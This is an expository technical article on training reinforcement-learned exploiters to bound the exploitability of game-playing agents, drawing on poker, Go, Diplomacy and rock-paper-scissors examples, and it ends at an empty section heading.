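# Reinforcement-learned best responses as lower bounds on exploitability in large games

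## Games, best responses and exploitability

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is the average amount it loses per game to the opponent best suited to beating it, minus whatever even a perfect player would lose because of the game's rules. The measure comes from game theory, and computer poker researchers have long used it to judge their programs. A computer can calculate it exactly in a small game, but not in a large one such as no-limit poker, Go or StarCraft II, so researchers train an opponent instead. They hold the policy of the agent being tested fixed, and call it the *frozen agent*. They then use search or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward, here the result of the game) to produce an *exploiter*, an agent meant only to beat the frozen one. The exploiter's average winnings, after the same adjustment for the rules, can't exceed the frozen agent's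 exploitability, so they give a lower bound on it.

### Policies and information states

In a two-player game, each player $i$ follows a policy $\pi_i$, which assigns a probability to every legal move in every situation the player can face. Player $i$'s expected payoff, $u_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, is the average result over the players' random choices and chance events such as the deal of the cards. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so $u_1 = -u_2$ for every pair of policies.

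In many games, players cannot see the full state of the game. A poker player knows their own cards, the cards on the table and every bet so far, but not the opponent's hand. The player's *information state* is everything they have observed up to that point, and it may fit many true states of the game. A policy can depend only on the information state. In Go and chess nothing is hidden, so each information state fits only one true state.

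Games with simultaneous moves can also be represented as a sequence of turns. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library of games for reinforcement learning research, presents rock-paper-scissors this way. The first player writes a move on a piece of paper and lays it face down, the second player does the same, and then both turn their papers over. Because the second player chooses without seeing the first player's move, the second player's information state covers three histories, one each for rock, paper and scissors on the hidden paper.

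Suppose that the first player is a frozen agent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, and that a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The second player's options look like this:

| Second player's move | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

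A second player who mixes the three moves equally earns the average of the last column, which is zero. One who always plays paper earns an average of 0.25 per game. No mixture can do better, since its payoff is a weighted average of the rows, so "always paper" is the *best response*, meaning a policy with the highest expected payoff against a given fixed opponent. The second player would win every game if it could see the first player's hidden move, but it can't, so it has to make one choice for all three histories.

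In symbols, with $\pi_{-i}$ for the policy of player $i$'s opponent, a best response is

$$b_i(\pi_{-i}) \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} \; u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

There may be several best responses to the same policy, and they all earn the same.

### From best response to exploitability

Losing to a best response is not always a fault. The first player may simply have the better seat. The baseline is the *game value*, the expected payoff when both sides play optimally:

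$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2), \qquad v_2^* = -v_1^*.$$

In the first expression, player 1 chooses a policy knowing that the opponent will pick the most damaging reply, and the second reverses the order. The two are equal in two-player zero-sum games. A pair of policies that attains this value is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who uses an equilibrium policy earns at least the game value on average against any opponent. Rock-paper-scissors has value zero. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that its only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

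Other games favor one player. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, calculated a value for the first player of about 0.67 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither side sees the other's marks, and 1.00 in 3×3 Dark Hex, a small connection game with hidden stones. An optimal first player wins every game of this Dark Hex, so losing all of them does not show a weakness in the second player.

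Exploitability in one seat therefore counts only the loss beyond the game value:

$$\varepsilon_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - u_i\big(\pi_i,\, b_{-i}(\pi_i)\big).$$

For the rock-heavy agent this is $0 - (-0.25) = 0.25$. An agent that plays both seats has a policy for each, $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and its exploitability is the average over the two:

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) + \varepsilon_2(\pi_2)}{2} = \frac{u_1\big(b_1(\pi_2), \pi_2\big) + u_2\big(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)\big)}{2}.$$

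The game values cancel in the last expression because they sum to zero. This helps in practice because, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, nobody can compute the value of a game as large as poker, but neither player has an advantage if they swap seats. The expression is now the average winnings of a best-responding opponent who plays half its games in each seat. An agent that favours rock in both seats has exploitability 0.25. If it played rock, paper and scissors equally often in the second seat, its exploitability would be 0.125.

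Many papers report *NashConv* instead, which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

$$\delta_i(\pi) = u_i\big(b_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}\big) - u_i(\pi), \qquad \text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi) + \delta_2(\pi) = 2\,\text{expl}(\pi).$$

The subscripts can be confusing because $\delta_1$ is player 1's possible gain, but in an otherwise even game a large $\delta_1$ points to a flaw in player 2's strategy, $\pi_2$.

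*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduced published results, had to convert everything to one measure because the original papers used both exploitability and NashConv. In poker, both are usually given in mbb/h, thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets. An agent that folds every hand of two-player hold'em loses 1,000 mbb/h when it posts the big blind and 500 when it posts the small blind. Johanson and colleagues list this agent at 750 mbb/h, which is its exploitability, the average of the two losses. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) lists it at 1,500 mbb/h, which is its NashConv, the sum.

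### Match results and the worst case

An agent's results against other agents are a poor guide to its exploitability, although they are the usual way to evaluate it and are sensible for many purposes. Against an opponent that chooses evenly at random among rock, paper and scissors, the rock-heavy agent breaks even on average, as a perfect player would, so playing more games would not distinguish the two.

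A larger field of opponents does not necessarily help. In a league made up of the rock-heavy agent, an even mixer and a player who always chooses scissors, the rock-heavy agent comes first because it wins an average of 0.25 per game against the scissors player. The even mixer comes second because it averages zero against both opponents, even though no player can beat it on average. If a player who always chooses paper replaces the scissors player, the rock-heavy agent drops to last place with its policy unchanged.

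Ratings have the same problem. An Elo rating, familiar from chess, is a single number per player, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. This works when strength is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C. Timbers and colleagues observe that agents often violate this, with C beating A, and that such cycles make Elo problematic. The simplest example has three players, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors. In a round robin, each wins every game against one rival and loses every game to the other, so all three get equal ratings. Elo then predicts an even score for each pairing, although the same player always wins. A player who mixes the three moves evenly gets the same rating too, but has an exploitability of 0, while the other three each have an exploitability of 1.

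Cycles also mean that each new version of an agent can beat the last without becoming less exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, a developer who trains each version to beat the last may go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version always beats the one before, but exploitability stays at its maximum. Rudolph and colleagues say this kind of cycling is why naive self-play, in which an agent learns only by playing against itself, can fail badly in games with hidden information.

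Real poker programs show a similar gap between results and worst-case loss. Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All seven played heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Rockhopper ranked first in the competition.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
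|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

The winner was more than twice as exploitable as two programs that it narrowly beat. PULPO, the second most exploitable program, won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against the field. Its designers accepted higher exploitability in exchange for larger profits from weak opponents.

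The exploitability figures do not make the tournament ranking wrong, because they describe what a fully informed adversary could do, and a program may play for years without meeting one. Johanson and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a strong human professional aims to win at least 50 mbb/h. Even the least exploitable program in the table could in principle lose at well over twice that rate, but the researchers thought an opponent without the program's complete policy in advance was unlikely to win that much.

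### Why the exact figure is out of reach

Computing a best response to a known policy takes one pass over the game tree, which contains every possible sequence of moves. The calculation starts at the endings, weights each payoff by the probability that chance and the frozen agent would make the moves leading to it, and works backwards. Where chance or the frozen agent moves, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the exploiter moves, it totals each action's value over all the histories in the same information state and keeps the action with the highest total. The value at the root is the best response's expected payoff. A second pass computes the best response for the other seat. For rock-paper-scissors, the tree has nine endings, and the first table above shows the entire calculation.

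There are few shortcuts in calculating a best response. The value of a move depends on the best play after it, so the continuations must be evaluated first. The right choice at an information state also depends on how likely each hidden history is, which in turn depends on everything the frozen agent would have done earlier. Branches that the frozen agent never enters can be skipped, so a deterministic agent takes less computation to check, but the exploiter's own options still multiply the number of branches at every turn.

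Heads-up limit hold'em was barely within reach. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted about 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points in it, meaning information states at which a player must act. The plain method has to visit every true state, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that this would take ten years even at three billion states a second. They cut the work to 76 processor-days. Their program walked over the public states of the game, as an onlooker who sees no private cards would know them, and handled all of a player's possible hands together at each one. It also merged deals that differ only in interchangeable suits, and exploited the fact that poker payoffs depend only on which hand ranks higher. The rest split into 24,570 independent pieces, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day. (Fast exact calculators now exist for some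 mid-sized games too.)

In no-limit hold'em a player may bet almost any whole number of chips, which makes the game tree enormous. For the version that the competition adopted in 2010, Johanson counted 6.4 × 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, or 2.8 × 10<sup>160</sup> after merging equivalent deals. At three billion states a second, a full pass through the tree would take more than 10<sup>147</sup> years. Go is larger still. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions on the full 19×19 board, which is about 2.1 × 10<sup>170</sup>. The number of different possible games is far greater.

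*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced *local best response*, an opponent that infers the frozen agent's likely hands from its policy. It looks one action ahead and values the rest of the hand by assuming that both players will check or call to the end. Its average winnings gave the first lower bounds on exploitability in no-limit poker.

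Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb/h from each of the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested, so all four would have lost far less to their worst-case opponent by folding every hand. Two of them were among the top three programs of the 2016 competition, whose matches against each other were each decided by fewer than 24 mbb/h. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head, but local best response won about 4,000 mbb/h from Slumbot and 3,300 from Act1. These figures suggest that Act1 was the less exploitable of the two, but they don't prove it because both are lower bounds.

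The check-or-call rule is specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues note that it is not obvious what should replace it in other games. Their own exploiter learns to estimate a game's outcome by playing against the frozen agent.

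## Why a learned exploiter gives only a lower bound

The value of a player's move depends on what the opponent will do, and during training both players usually keep changing. Freezing one player turns its moves into random events with fixed probabilities, like the deal of the cards, so only the exploiter has decisions left to make. The exploiter then faces a single-player problem, which is the kind reinforcement learning was designed to solve.

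### The game with one player frozen

Let $h$ be the history of a game so far, including any hidden cards. After the exploiter acts, chance and the frozen agent move until the exploiter's next turn or the end of the game, when the exploiter receives its payoff. The rules fix the probabilities of chance events, and the frozen agent's policy $\pi_{-i}$ fixes those of its moves. The exploiter therefore faces a *Markov decision process* with state $h$, meaning that the current state and the exploiter's action determine the odds of what comes next. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) applies this reduction to SearchBot, an agent that plays a seven-player board game of conquest without communication between the players. With six players frozen, the seventh can treat their moves as part of the environment.

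When the frozen agent holds private information, the exploiter can't see $h$. It sees only its own information state $s_i$, and the problem becomes a *partially observable* Markov decision process. The exploiter must then act on the odds of each history that fits what it has seen:

$$\Pr(h \mid s_i) = \frac{p_c(h)\, p_{-i}(h)}{\sum_{h' \in s_i} p_c(h')\, p_{-i}(h')}.$$

Here $p_c(h)$ is the product of the probabilities of the chance events along $h$, and $p_{-i}(h)$ is the same product for the frozen agent's moves. The exploiter's own probabilities cancel because it made the same moves in every history in $s_i$.

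Suppose a frozen poker agent is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a weak one, and it bets all its strong hands and a third of its weak ones. After a bet, the probability of a strong hand is $0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75$. These odds don't depend on how the exploiter has played, so each information state can serve as a state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The optimal policy in that process earns the highest possible expected payoff against $\pi_{-i}$, so it is by definition a best response. The exploiter doesn't have to calculate the odds, because it can learn whether calling or folding earns more by trying both often enough after a bet.

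A finite problem of this kind always has an optimal policy that never randomises, such as "always paper" against the rock-heavy agent. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) explains that exploiting a fixed agent is much easier than training one that is hard to exploit, because the exploiter doesn't need to balance the probabilities of its actions. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, the researchers considered a small neural network sufficient for the exploiter because the agent's policy was fixed. They trained a separate exploiter for each seat and warned that an optimal exploiter might find better exploits.

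In the worst case, the single-player problem is still very hard. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that the reduction also works in reverse, so a game against a fixed opponent can reproduce any partially observable decision problem. The opponent's moves replace the observations. It remembers the full history and picks each move with the probability the original problem assigns to the corresponding observation. The new game is twice as long and has a similar number of states. For some partially observable problems, the number of attempts needed to learn them grows exponentially with their length, so the same must be true of learning a best response to some frozen agents. This can happen even when the whole board is visible, because the opponent's choices may depend on earlier moves that the current position doesn't show.

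### The inequality

Let $\rho_i$ be the policy that the exploiter ends up with in seat $i$. A best response earns the maximum over all policies, and $\rho_i$ is one of them, so

$$u_i(\rho_i, \pi_{-i}) \le u_i\big(b_i(\pi_{-i}), \pi_{-i}\big).$$

Adding the two seats gives

$$u_1(\rho_1, \pi_2) + u_2(\pi_1, \rho_2) \;\le\; u_1\big(b_1(\pi_2), \pi_2\big) + u_2\big(\pi_1, b_2(\pi_1)\big) = \text{NashConv}(\pi).$$

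*Approximate Exploitability* calls the left-hand side the approximate NashConv. Half of it is a lower bound on exploitability, with equality only if both exploiters are best responses. The argument holds for any $\rho_i$, whether trained or chosen at random.

Suppose that training against the rock-heavy agent produces an exploiter that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40%. Paper earns 0.25 per game and rock earns 0, so the exploiter averages $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The best response would earn 0.25, but nobody could tell from the 0.15 alone that another 0.10 was available, because the same exploiter would also average 0.15 against an agent that plays rock 29 times in 60, paper 11 times and scissors 20 times. Against that agent, paper and rock both earn 0.15 and scissors loses, so 0.15 is the most that anyone can win.

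In a game this small, a researcher could sort the results by move and see that paper does better than rock, but only because the exploiter plays both. If the exploiter had settled on rock, it would average zero, and the researcher could not tell from its games that paper wins.

In larger games the gap can be wide. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested three exploiters against DORA, an agent for a two-player version of Diplomacy in which one side plays France and the other Austria. DORA is superhuman at this version, with an average score of 78% against top players after a statistical correction for luck. An exploiter that treated DORA as a black box won 77.0% of its games. One that started from copies of DORA's neural networks won 90.5%. A third started from the same copies but kept the network that proposes moves fixed, and it won 65.7%. All three figures are valid lower bounds on a best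 response's win rate, but a researcher who had trained only the weakest exploiter would have underestimated that rate by about 25 percentage points, or more if 90.5% also falls short of the maximum.

An exploiter can also lose to the policy it is trying to exploit. *Approximate Exploitability* cites results for local best response, the one-step poker exploiter, that ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/h against the same frozen policy, depending on which bet sizes the exploiter could use. Exploitability is never below zero, so −867 is a valid lower bound but adds no information.

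### Why the exploiter plays both seats

A result from one seat is hard to interpret without the game value. If the exploiter plays first, the bound on the frozen agent's exploitability in the second seat is

$$\varepsilon_2(\pi_2) \ge u_1(\rho_1, \pi_2) - v_1^*.$$

Heads-up limit hold'em is one of the few large games for which researchers now have a good estimate of $v_1^*$. The program Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015, four years after Johanson and colleagues had called the value of a game that large infeasible to compute. Lisý and Bowling say the solution took more than 900 processor-years. Tunney's *Researchers Create Computer Program You’ll Never Beat At Poker* gives the dealer's advantage as 0.088 big blinds per hand, or 88 mbb/h.

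An exploiter might win 60 mbb/h as the dealer and lose 50 in the other seat. A perfect dealer would win at least 88 from anyone, so the win of 60 doesn't expose a weakness in the frozen agent. The loss of 50 does, because the agent, as the dealer, won 38 less than a perfect player would be sure of, which makes it exploitable by at least 38 mbb/h in that seat. Someone who didn't know the game value could still average the two results and get a valid lower bound of 5 mbb/h, because the dealer's advantage cancels out. Knowing the value raises the bound to 19, because exploitability can't be negative in either seat and the first result therefore counts as zero instead of −28.

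Using an agent's score against itself in place of the unknown game value can overstate how exploitable the agent is. Some baseline is needed when one side has an advantage. In the two-player Diplomacy game, France wins only about a third of games between agents of similar strength, so an exploiter that played only as Austria could win two-thirds without finding any weakness. Subtracting the self-play score would correct for this if the agent were equally good on both sides, but it may not be. In 3×3 Dark Hex, which an optimal first player always wins, suppose that an agent playing against itself wins only 80% of its games in the first seat, and that an exploiter in the same seat wins them all. The improvement of 20 percentage points comes from the agent's poor play as first player and is no evidence that the second-seat policy, which the exploiter was playing against, has a weakness.

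### What keeps the bound valid

Lisý and Bowling point out that their poker exploiter plays a legal strategy, so on average it can never win more than the worst-case opponent. Many handicaps on the exploiter keep its strategy legal and only make the bound looser.

An exploiter may, for instance, use only some of the legal actions. Lisý and Bowling tried this in no-limit hold'em against a program that always calls, for which the right answer is easy to work out. Each player has 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the cards are out and bets everything whenever it is more likely than not to win. It bets on half the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so it earns $\tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand. Local best response did as follows:

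| Actions allowed | Winnings (big blinds per hand) |
|---|---|
| Fold or call | 0 |
| Fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything | 34 |
| The same four, but only calling in the first two rounds | 49 |

An exploiter that cannot bet can only call and break even. When betting is allowed, it bets everything as soon as it becomes the favourite, often before the later cards have turned against it. Making it wait to bet therefore raised its winnings. Removing an option can help an approximate best response in this way, although it could never help a true one.

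An exploiter that plans ahead by predicting the frozen agent's replies can also predict them wrongly. In the Go experiments of *Approximate Exploitability*, the exploiter predicted replies with the agent's raw neural network, although the agent ran 800 search simulations before each move. Wrong predictions lead to worse moves, but the bound still held because the researchers counted the exploiter's wins against the full agent. Too little training or an unsuitable network can also weaken the exploiter's play without invalidating the bound.

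The exploiter may also have complete knowledge of the frozen agent's policy, since the definition of a best response assumes it. For example, it may know that the agent plays rock half the time, but it must not know which move the agent has drawn for the current game. Lisý and Bowling let their exploiter estimate an agent's probabilities by querying it repeatedly, provided that the agent's actual move comes from a fresh, independent draw.

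### What breaks it

An exploiter that sees hidden information is playing a different game, so its winnings can exceed the agent's true exploitability. Against the rock-heavy agent, seeing the face-down move would raise its winnings to 1 per game, four times the agent's true exploitability. A program that plans by simulation can use hidden information by accident. If it starts its simulations from the real state of the game, with the opponent's actual cards, its moves will depend on those cards. The exploiter in *Approximate Exploitability* instead deals the opponent a new hand for each simulation, according to the odds given the exploiter's information state.

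Another error is to count winnings against a stand-in for the agent as winnings against the agent itself. SearchBot took at least a minute per turn, which was too slow for training an exploiter against it, so the researchers trained a fast neural network to imitate it and trained the exploiter against six copies of this clone. The exploiter scored at least 42%, where an even share among seven players is 14.3%. The clone is weaker than SearchBot, and the paper treats the figure as a likely upper bound on what a similar exploiter would score against SearchBot. Two leading human players scored only 5.7% over 35 games against SearchBot itself.

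Training against a clone doesn't by itself prevent researchers from getting a valid lower bound, because it only gives the exploiter a wrong model of the agent. The researchers could have obtained one by playing the finished exploiter against the real SearchBot, however badly it did. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* sped up training enough to do without a clone. In that experiment, the strongest exploiter's win rate was 85.8% instead of 90.5% when DORA ran an additional search for good orders during play, so a figure for one configuration doesn't apply to another.

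The inequality also assumes that the agent's policy stays the same from game to game. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent, PlayCache, that shows how badly this assumption can fail. In the game it plays, the first player secretly chooses heads or tails. Chance then publicly picks one of two situations, and the second player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. PlayCache plays second. It plays heads in whichever situation comes up first and tails in the other, and it repeats those choices in every later game.

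A researcher who queries PlayCache in each situation will record heads in one and tails in the other. That fixed policy has an exploitability of zero, since any choice by the first player matches half the time. But PlayCache always plays heads in its very first game, so an opponent who also plays heads is certain to win 1 in that game, more than the supposed maximum of 0. Šustr and colleagues argue that an agent with memory should be tested by solving a single-player problem that spans a whole series of games. The size of this problem grows exponentially with the length of the series.

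The evaluation must also use the real game's scoring rules. SearchBot averaged 26.6% against people on a Diplomacy website, where most of its games divided the points in a draw differently from its training games. Under the training rule, it would have averaged 30.9% in the same games. The first version of *Approximate Exploitability* reports a Go exploiter that won through computer scoring of positions that human players would have counted as losses for it. Later attacks on Go programs raised the same issue.

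Finally, the inequality holds for expected winnings. Average winnings over a finite number of games can exceed the true exploitability by luck, so a reported bound needs a margin of error.

### When every agent looks fully exploitable

Even an exact exploitability value may be of little use in games such as chess and Go, which have no hidden information or chance events. If the frozen agent is deterministic, always choosing the same move in the same position, an opponent who has beaten it once can repeat the moves and win again. Suppose a strong chess program has one losing line as White and one as Black, each forty moves long and very hard to find. A best response wins every game, so with a win worth 1, the program's exploitability is 1. A program that resigns on its first move also has an exploitability of 1. *Approximate Exploitability* uses a similar pair to argue that exploitability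 doesn't fully describe an agent's strength.

Randomness in the agent's play reduces this effect. If the agent varied its moves so that the losing line worked only one time in ten, and the other games were draws, its exploitability would be 0.1. In poker, chance and hidden cards also reduce the effect, and some mistakes lose more than others because pots vary in size.

Learned exploiters often come close to a 100% win rate in practice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploiters trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 96% and 91% of games on the two sides against an agent from independent training. They won 94% on both sides against an agent from league training, which uses a population of opponents. Each agent did better than the other on one side, and the differences are about as large as the margins of error, so the scores barely distinguish the two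 agents. A frozen agent that loses nearly every game to an exploiter may still play well by human standards. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* notes that superhuman Go programs can be more than 1,000 Elo points apart. At that gap, the stronger program should score about 99.7% against the weaker one, even without being trained to beat it.

Agents with similar exploitability scores can differ in how much effort it takes to find an exploit. In Leduc poker, a small game used for testing, *Approximate Exploitability* compared a program that always folds with one that had run seven rounds of CFR+, an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium. Their exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the exploiter needed more training to beat the CFR+ program. In the Go experiments of the paper's first version, the exploiter eventually found a highly effective attack however many simulations the agent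 used per move, but it took much longer when the agent used more simulations.

However, effort is less clearly defined than exploitability. It depends on the exploiter's algorithm, starting point and computing power. Training time is an upper bound on how hard the agent is to beat, since a better method might find the same weakness sooner. The search also has to succeed only once, because anyone with a record of a winning game against a deterministic agent can copy the winner's moves.

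## Training an exploiter with standard reinforcement learning

Freezing the agent's policy leaves a single-player problem, so researchers can train an exploiter with a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm, such as those used to play Atari games or make a simulated robot walk. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* lists implementations of two that researchers often use for exploiters, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). Exploiters that also plan ahead by search take more work to build.

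### Setting up the training loop

The researcher first writes a wrapper around the game that makes the frozen agent part of the environment. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Start a new game and play any chance events and frozen-agent moves that come before the exploiter's first turn.
2. Show the exploiter its observation and let it choose a move.
3. Play that move, then the replies of the frozen agent and of chance, until the exploiter's next turn or the end of the game.
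4. Store the observation, the move, the reward and the next observation.
5. Use the stored experience to adjust the exploiter's neural network, and leave the frozen agent's network alone.

The wrapper should contain the agent exactly as it will play in the evaluation. For example, Solly, the Liar's Poker agent in *Beyond Reasoning*, never makes a move to which its network gives a probability below 3%. Its developers added this rule because the network always gives disastrous moves a small probability. An exploiter trained against the network without this rule could learn to rely on blunders that Solly never makes.

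Next, the researcher decides what the exploiter observes and remembers. Ideally, it gets its full information state. This is easy in the three-player version of Liar's Poker that Solly plays, where 170 numbers encode a player's hand and seat and every bid and challenge so far. It is harder in a video game, because a single screen image doesn't show whether a fighter is rising or falling. *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis by Zihan Ding, describes a platform for fighting games that stacks recent images, 12 by default in Street Fighter II. Unless its network has a memory, an exploiter with this input can't react to anything that happened before the oldest image, so it may miss weaknesses that take longer to set up.

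The natural reward is the game's own payoff, which usually arrives only at the end. In a long game, this tells the exploiter very little about which of its many moves helped. The thesis reports that standard algorithms learned poorly in the fighting games from wins and losses alone, so it adds a reward at every step:

$$r_t = \alpha\,\big(\lambda D_t - L_t + b_t\big).$$

Here $D_t$ is the damage the learner has just inflicted, $L_t$ is the damage it has just taken, $b_t$ is a bonus or penalty at the end of the fight, and $\alpha$ sets the overall scale. The weight $\lambda$ controls aggression and is 3 in Street Fighter II. A learner that inflicts 20 points of damage while taking 30 therefore earns $3 \times 20 - 30 = 30$ before scaling, although the exchange left it worse off. In the thesis, the shaped reward is meant to agree with the win rate on average, but a policy that maximizes one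 may not maximize the other, so the final evaluation must count actual wins.

Finally, the researcher trains a separate exploiter for each seat. One network could learn all the seats if its input included the seat number, which is how Solly learned. But separate exploiters are simpler and show whether the frozen agent is weaker in one seat than in another.

### DQN and PPO

DQN learns to predict how much each move will earn. Its network outputs an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward if the exploiter makes move $a$ in information state $s$ and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move, the algorithm compares this estimate with a target,

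$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s', a'),$$

and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. The target adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the best move at the exploiter's next turn, $s'$. The hat marks an older copy of the network, which keeps the target from shifting at every step. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 if the exploiter should value late rewards as much as early ones, and slightly less in many implementations. DQN stores its past moves in a *replay buffer* and learns from each of them many times. During training it usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks at random so as to discover alternatives.

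The frozen poker agent from the previous section holds a strong hand 75% of the time when it bets. Suppose that when the exploiter calls, it gains 5 chips if the agent's hand is weak and loses 1 if it is strong. DQN's estimate for calling then settles near $0.25 \times 5 - 0.75 \times 1 = 0.5$. Folding returns 0, so the exploiter learns to call.

PPO adjusts the exploiter's policy directly. It plays a batch of games, estimates whether each move turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better ones more likely. A second network usually supplies the expectation. To prevent one lucky batch from changing the policy too much, PPO maximizes the average of

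$$\min\big(w\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(w,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,\hat{A}\big), \qquad w = \frac{\rho_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\rho_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

$\hat{A}$ is the estimated advantage of the move over the exploiter's usual play, and $w$ is the move's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function holds $w$ between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c = 0.2$, if the exploiter used to make a good move 10% of the time, there is no further incentive to raise that probability once it reaches 12%. The next batch can raise it again.

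DQN suits games with few legal moves. It reuses old experience, which helps most when games are slow to simulate. It has to estimate the value of every move, so it is awkward to use when moves are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. PPO handles continuous moves easily. It discards each batch after a few updates and so needs many more games than DQN, but a fast simulator can generate them on many processors at once. PPO's policy randomizes during training, whereas a trained DQN exploiter always picks the move with the highest estimate. Either kind of policy works, since a best response never has to randomize.

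### Choosing a checkpoint and scoring it

An exploiter's results go up and down during training, so researchers save copies, called *checkpoints*, and decide later which to use. After training, they should turn off DQN's exploratory random moves, which cost the exploiter money and are no longer useful.

Reporting the best measured result among several checkpoints inflates the estimate. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true average payoff of 0.10 per game, in a game that pays 1 or −1, and a researcher tests each over 1,000 games. The highest measured average will typically be about 0.15. Estimating the chosen checkpoint's average from a fresh set of games alone removes this bias.

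*Beyond Reasoning* averages the last ten evaluations of each exploiter, each over 1,000 rounds, instead of selecting the best one. This average estimates the expected reward of an exploiter that chooses one of the ten checkpoints at random before each round, which is a valid lower bound. The experiments with DQN exploiters in *Reinforcement Learning* instead report the highest point on a smoothed curve of the exploiter's rewards during training. Smoothing reduces the effect of luck on this maximum but doesn't remove it.

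The thesis checked its DQN exploiter against equilibrium policies in two small, randomly generated games, where the correct score is zero. The exploiter scored −0.027 in one and −0.082 in the other, and the thesis concludes that it approximates a best response very well. However, an equilibrium policy is an easy target, because all the moves that an optimal opponent might use earn the same against it, and the exploiter only has to avoid the others. In rock-paper-scissors, even an untrained exploiter would average zero against an opponent that plays each move equally often. A policy with one narrow weakness would be a better test of whether the exploiter can find weaknesses.

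### Where the method came from

Some early work studied auctions in which bidders don't know what the goods are worth to their rivals. Greenwald, Sodomka and Li (2012), in *Approximating Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information and Multi-Unit Demand*, held the other bidders' strategies fixed, estimated the resulting decision problem by simulation and solved it. They searched for an approximate equilibrium by repeating this for each bidder in turn. Their *Solving for Best Responses and Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games with Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017) describes the general method, which uses the reduction to a single-player problem from the previous section and then applies reinforcement learning to simulated play.

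Lanctot and colleagues mention another early use, in studies that simulate a game with a limited set of strategies and look for an equilibrium among them. A reinforcement learner could then check the equilibrium by looking for a profitable strategy outside the set, much as an exploiter does today. Their own algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), uses learned best responses to train agents. Each new policy learns to beat a mixture of the opponent's earlier policies and then joins the collection.

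Neural fictitious self-play (2016), an earlier method by Heinrich and Silver, also learns a best response inside its training loop. According to the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), DQN learns to beat the opponent's average play, while a second network learns to imitate the agent's past behaviour. The survey traces the method to a weakened form of fictitious play, a classic procedure in which each player responds to the opponent's average past play. The weakened form allows responses that are only approximately best, so an algorithm such as DQN can supply them.

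Poker researchers then began to use learned best responses to evaluate agents. Steinberger's PokerRL (2019), an open-source framework for training poker agents, includes a learned best response as an evaluation method alongside local best response. Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020) used the same approach to evaluate DREAM, an algorithm that learns poker from sampled hands.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robot contests

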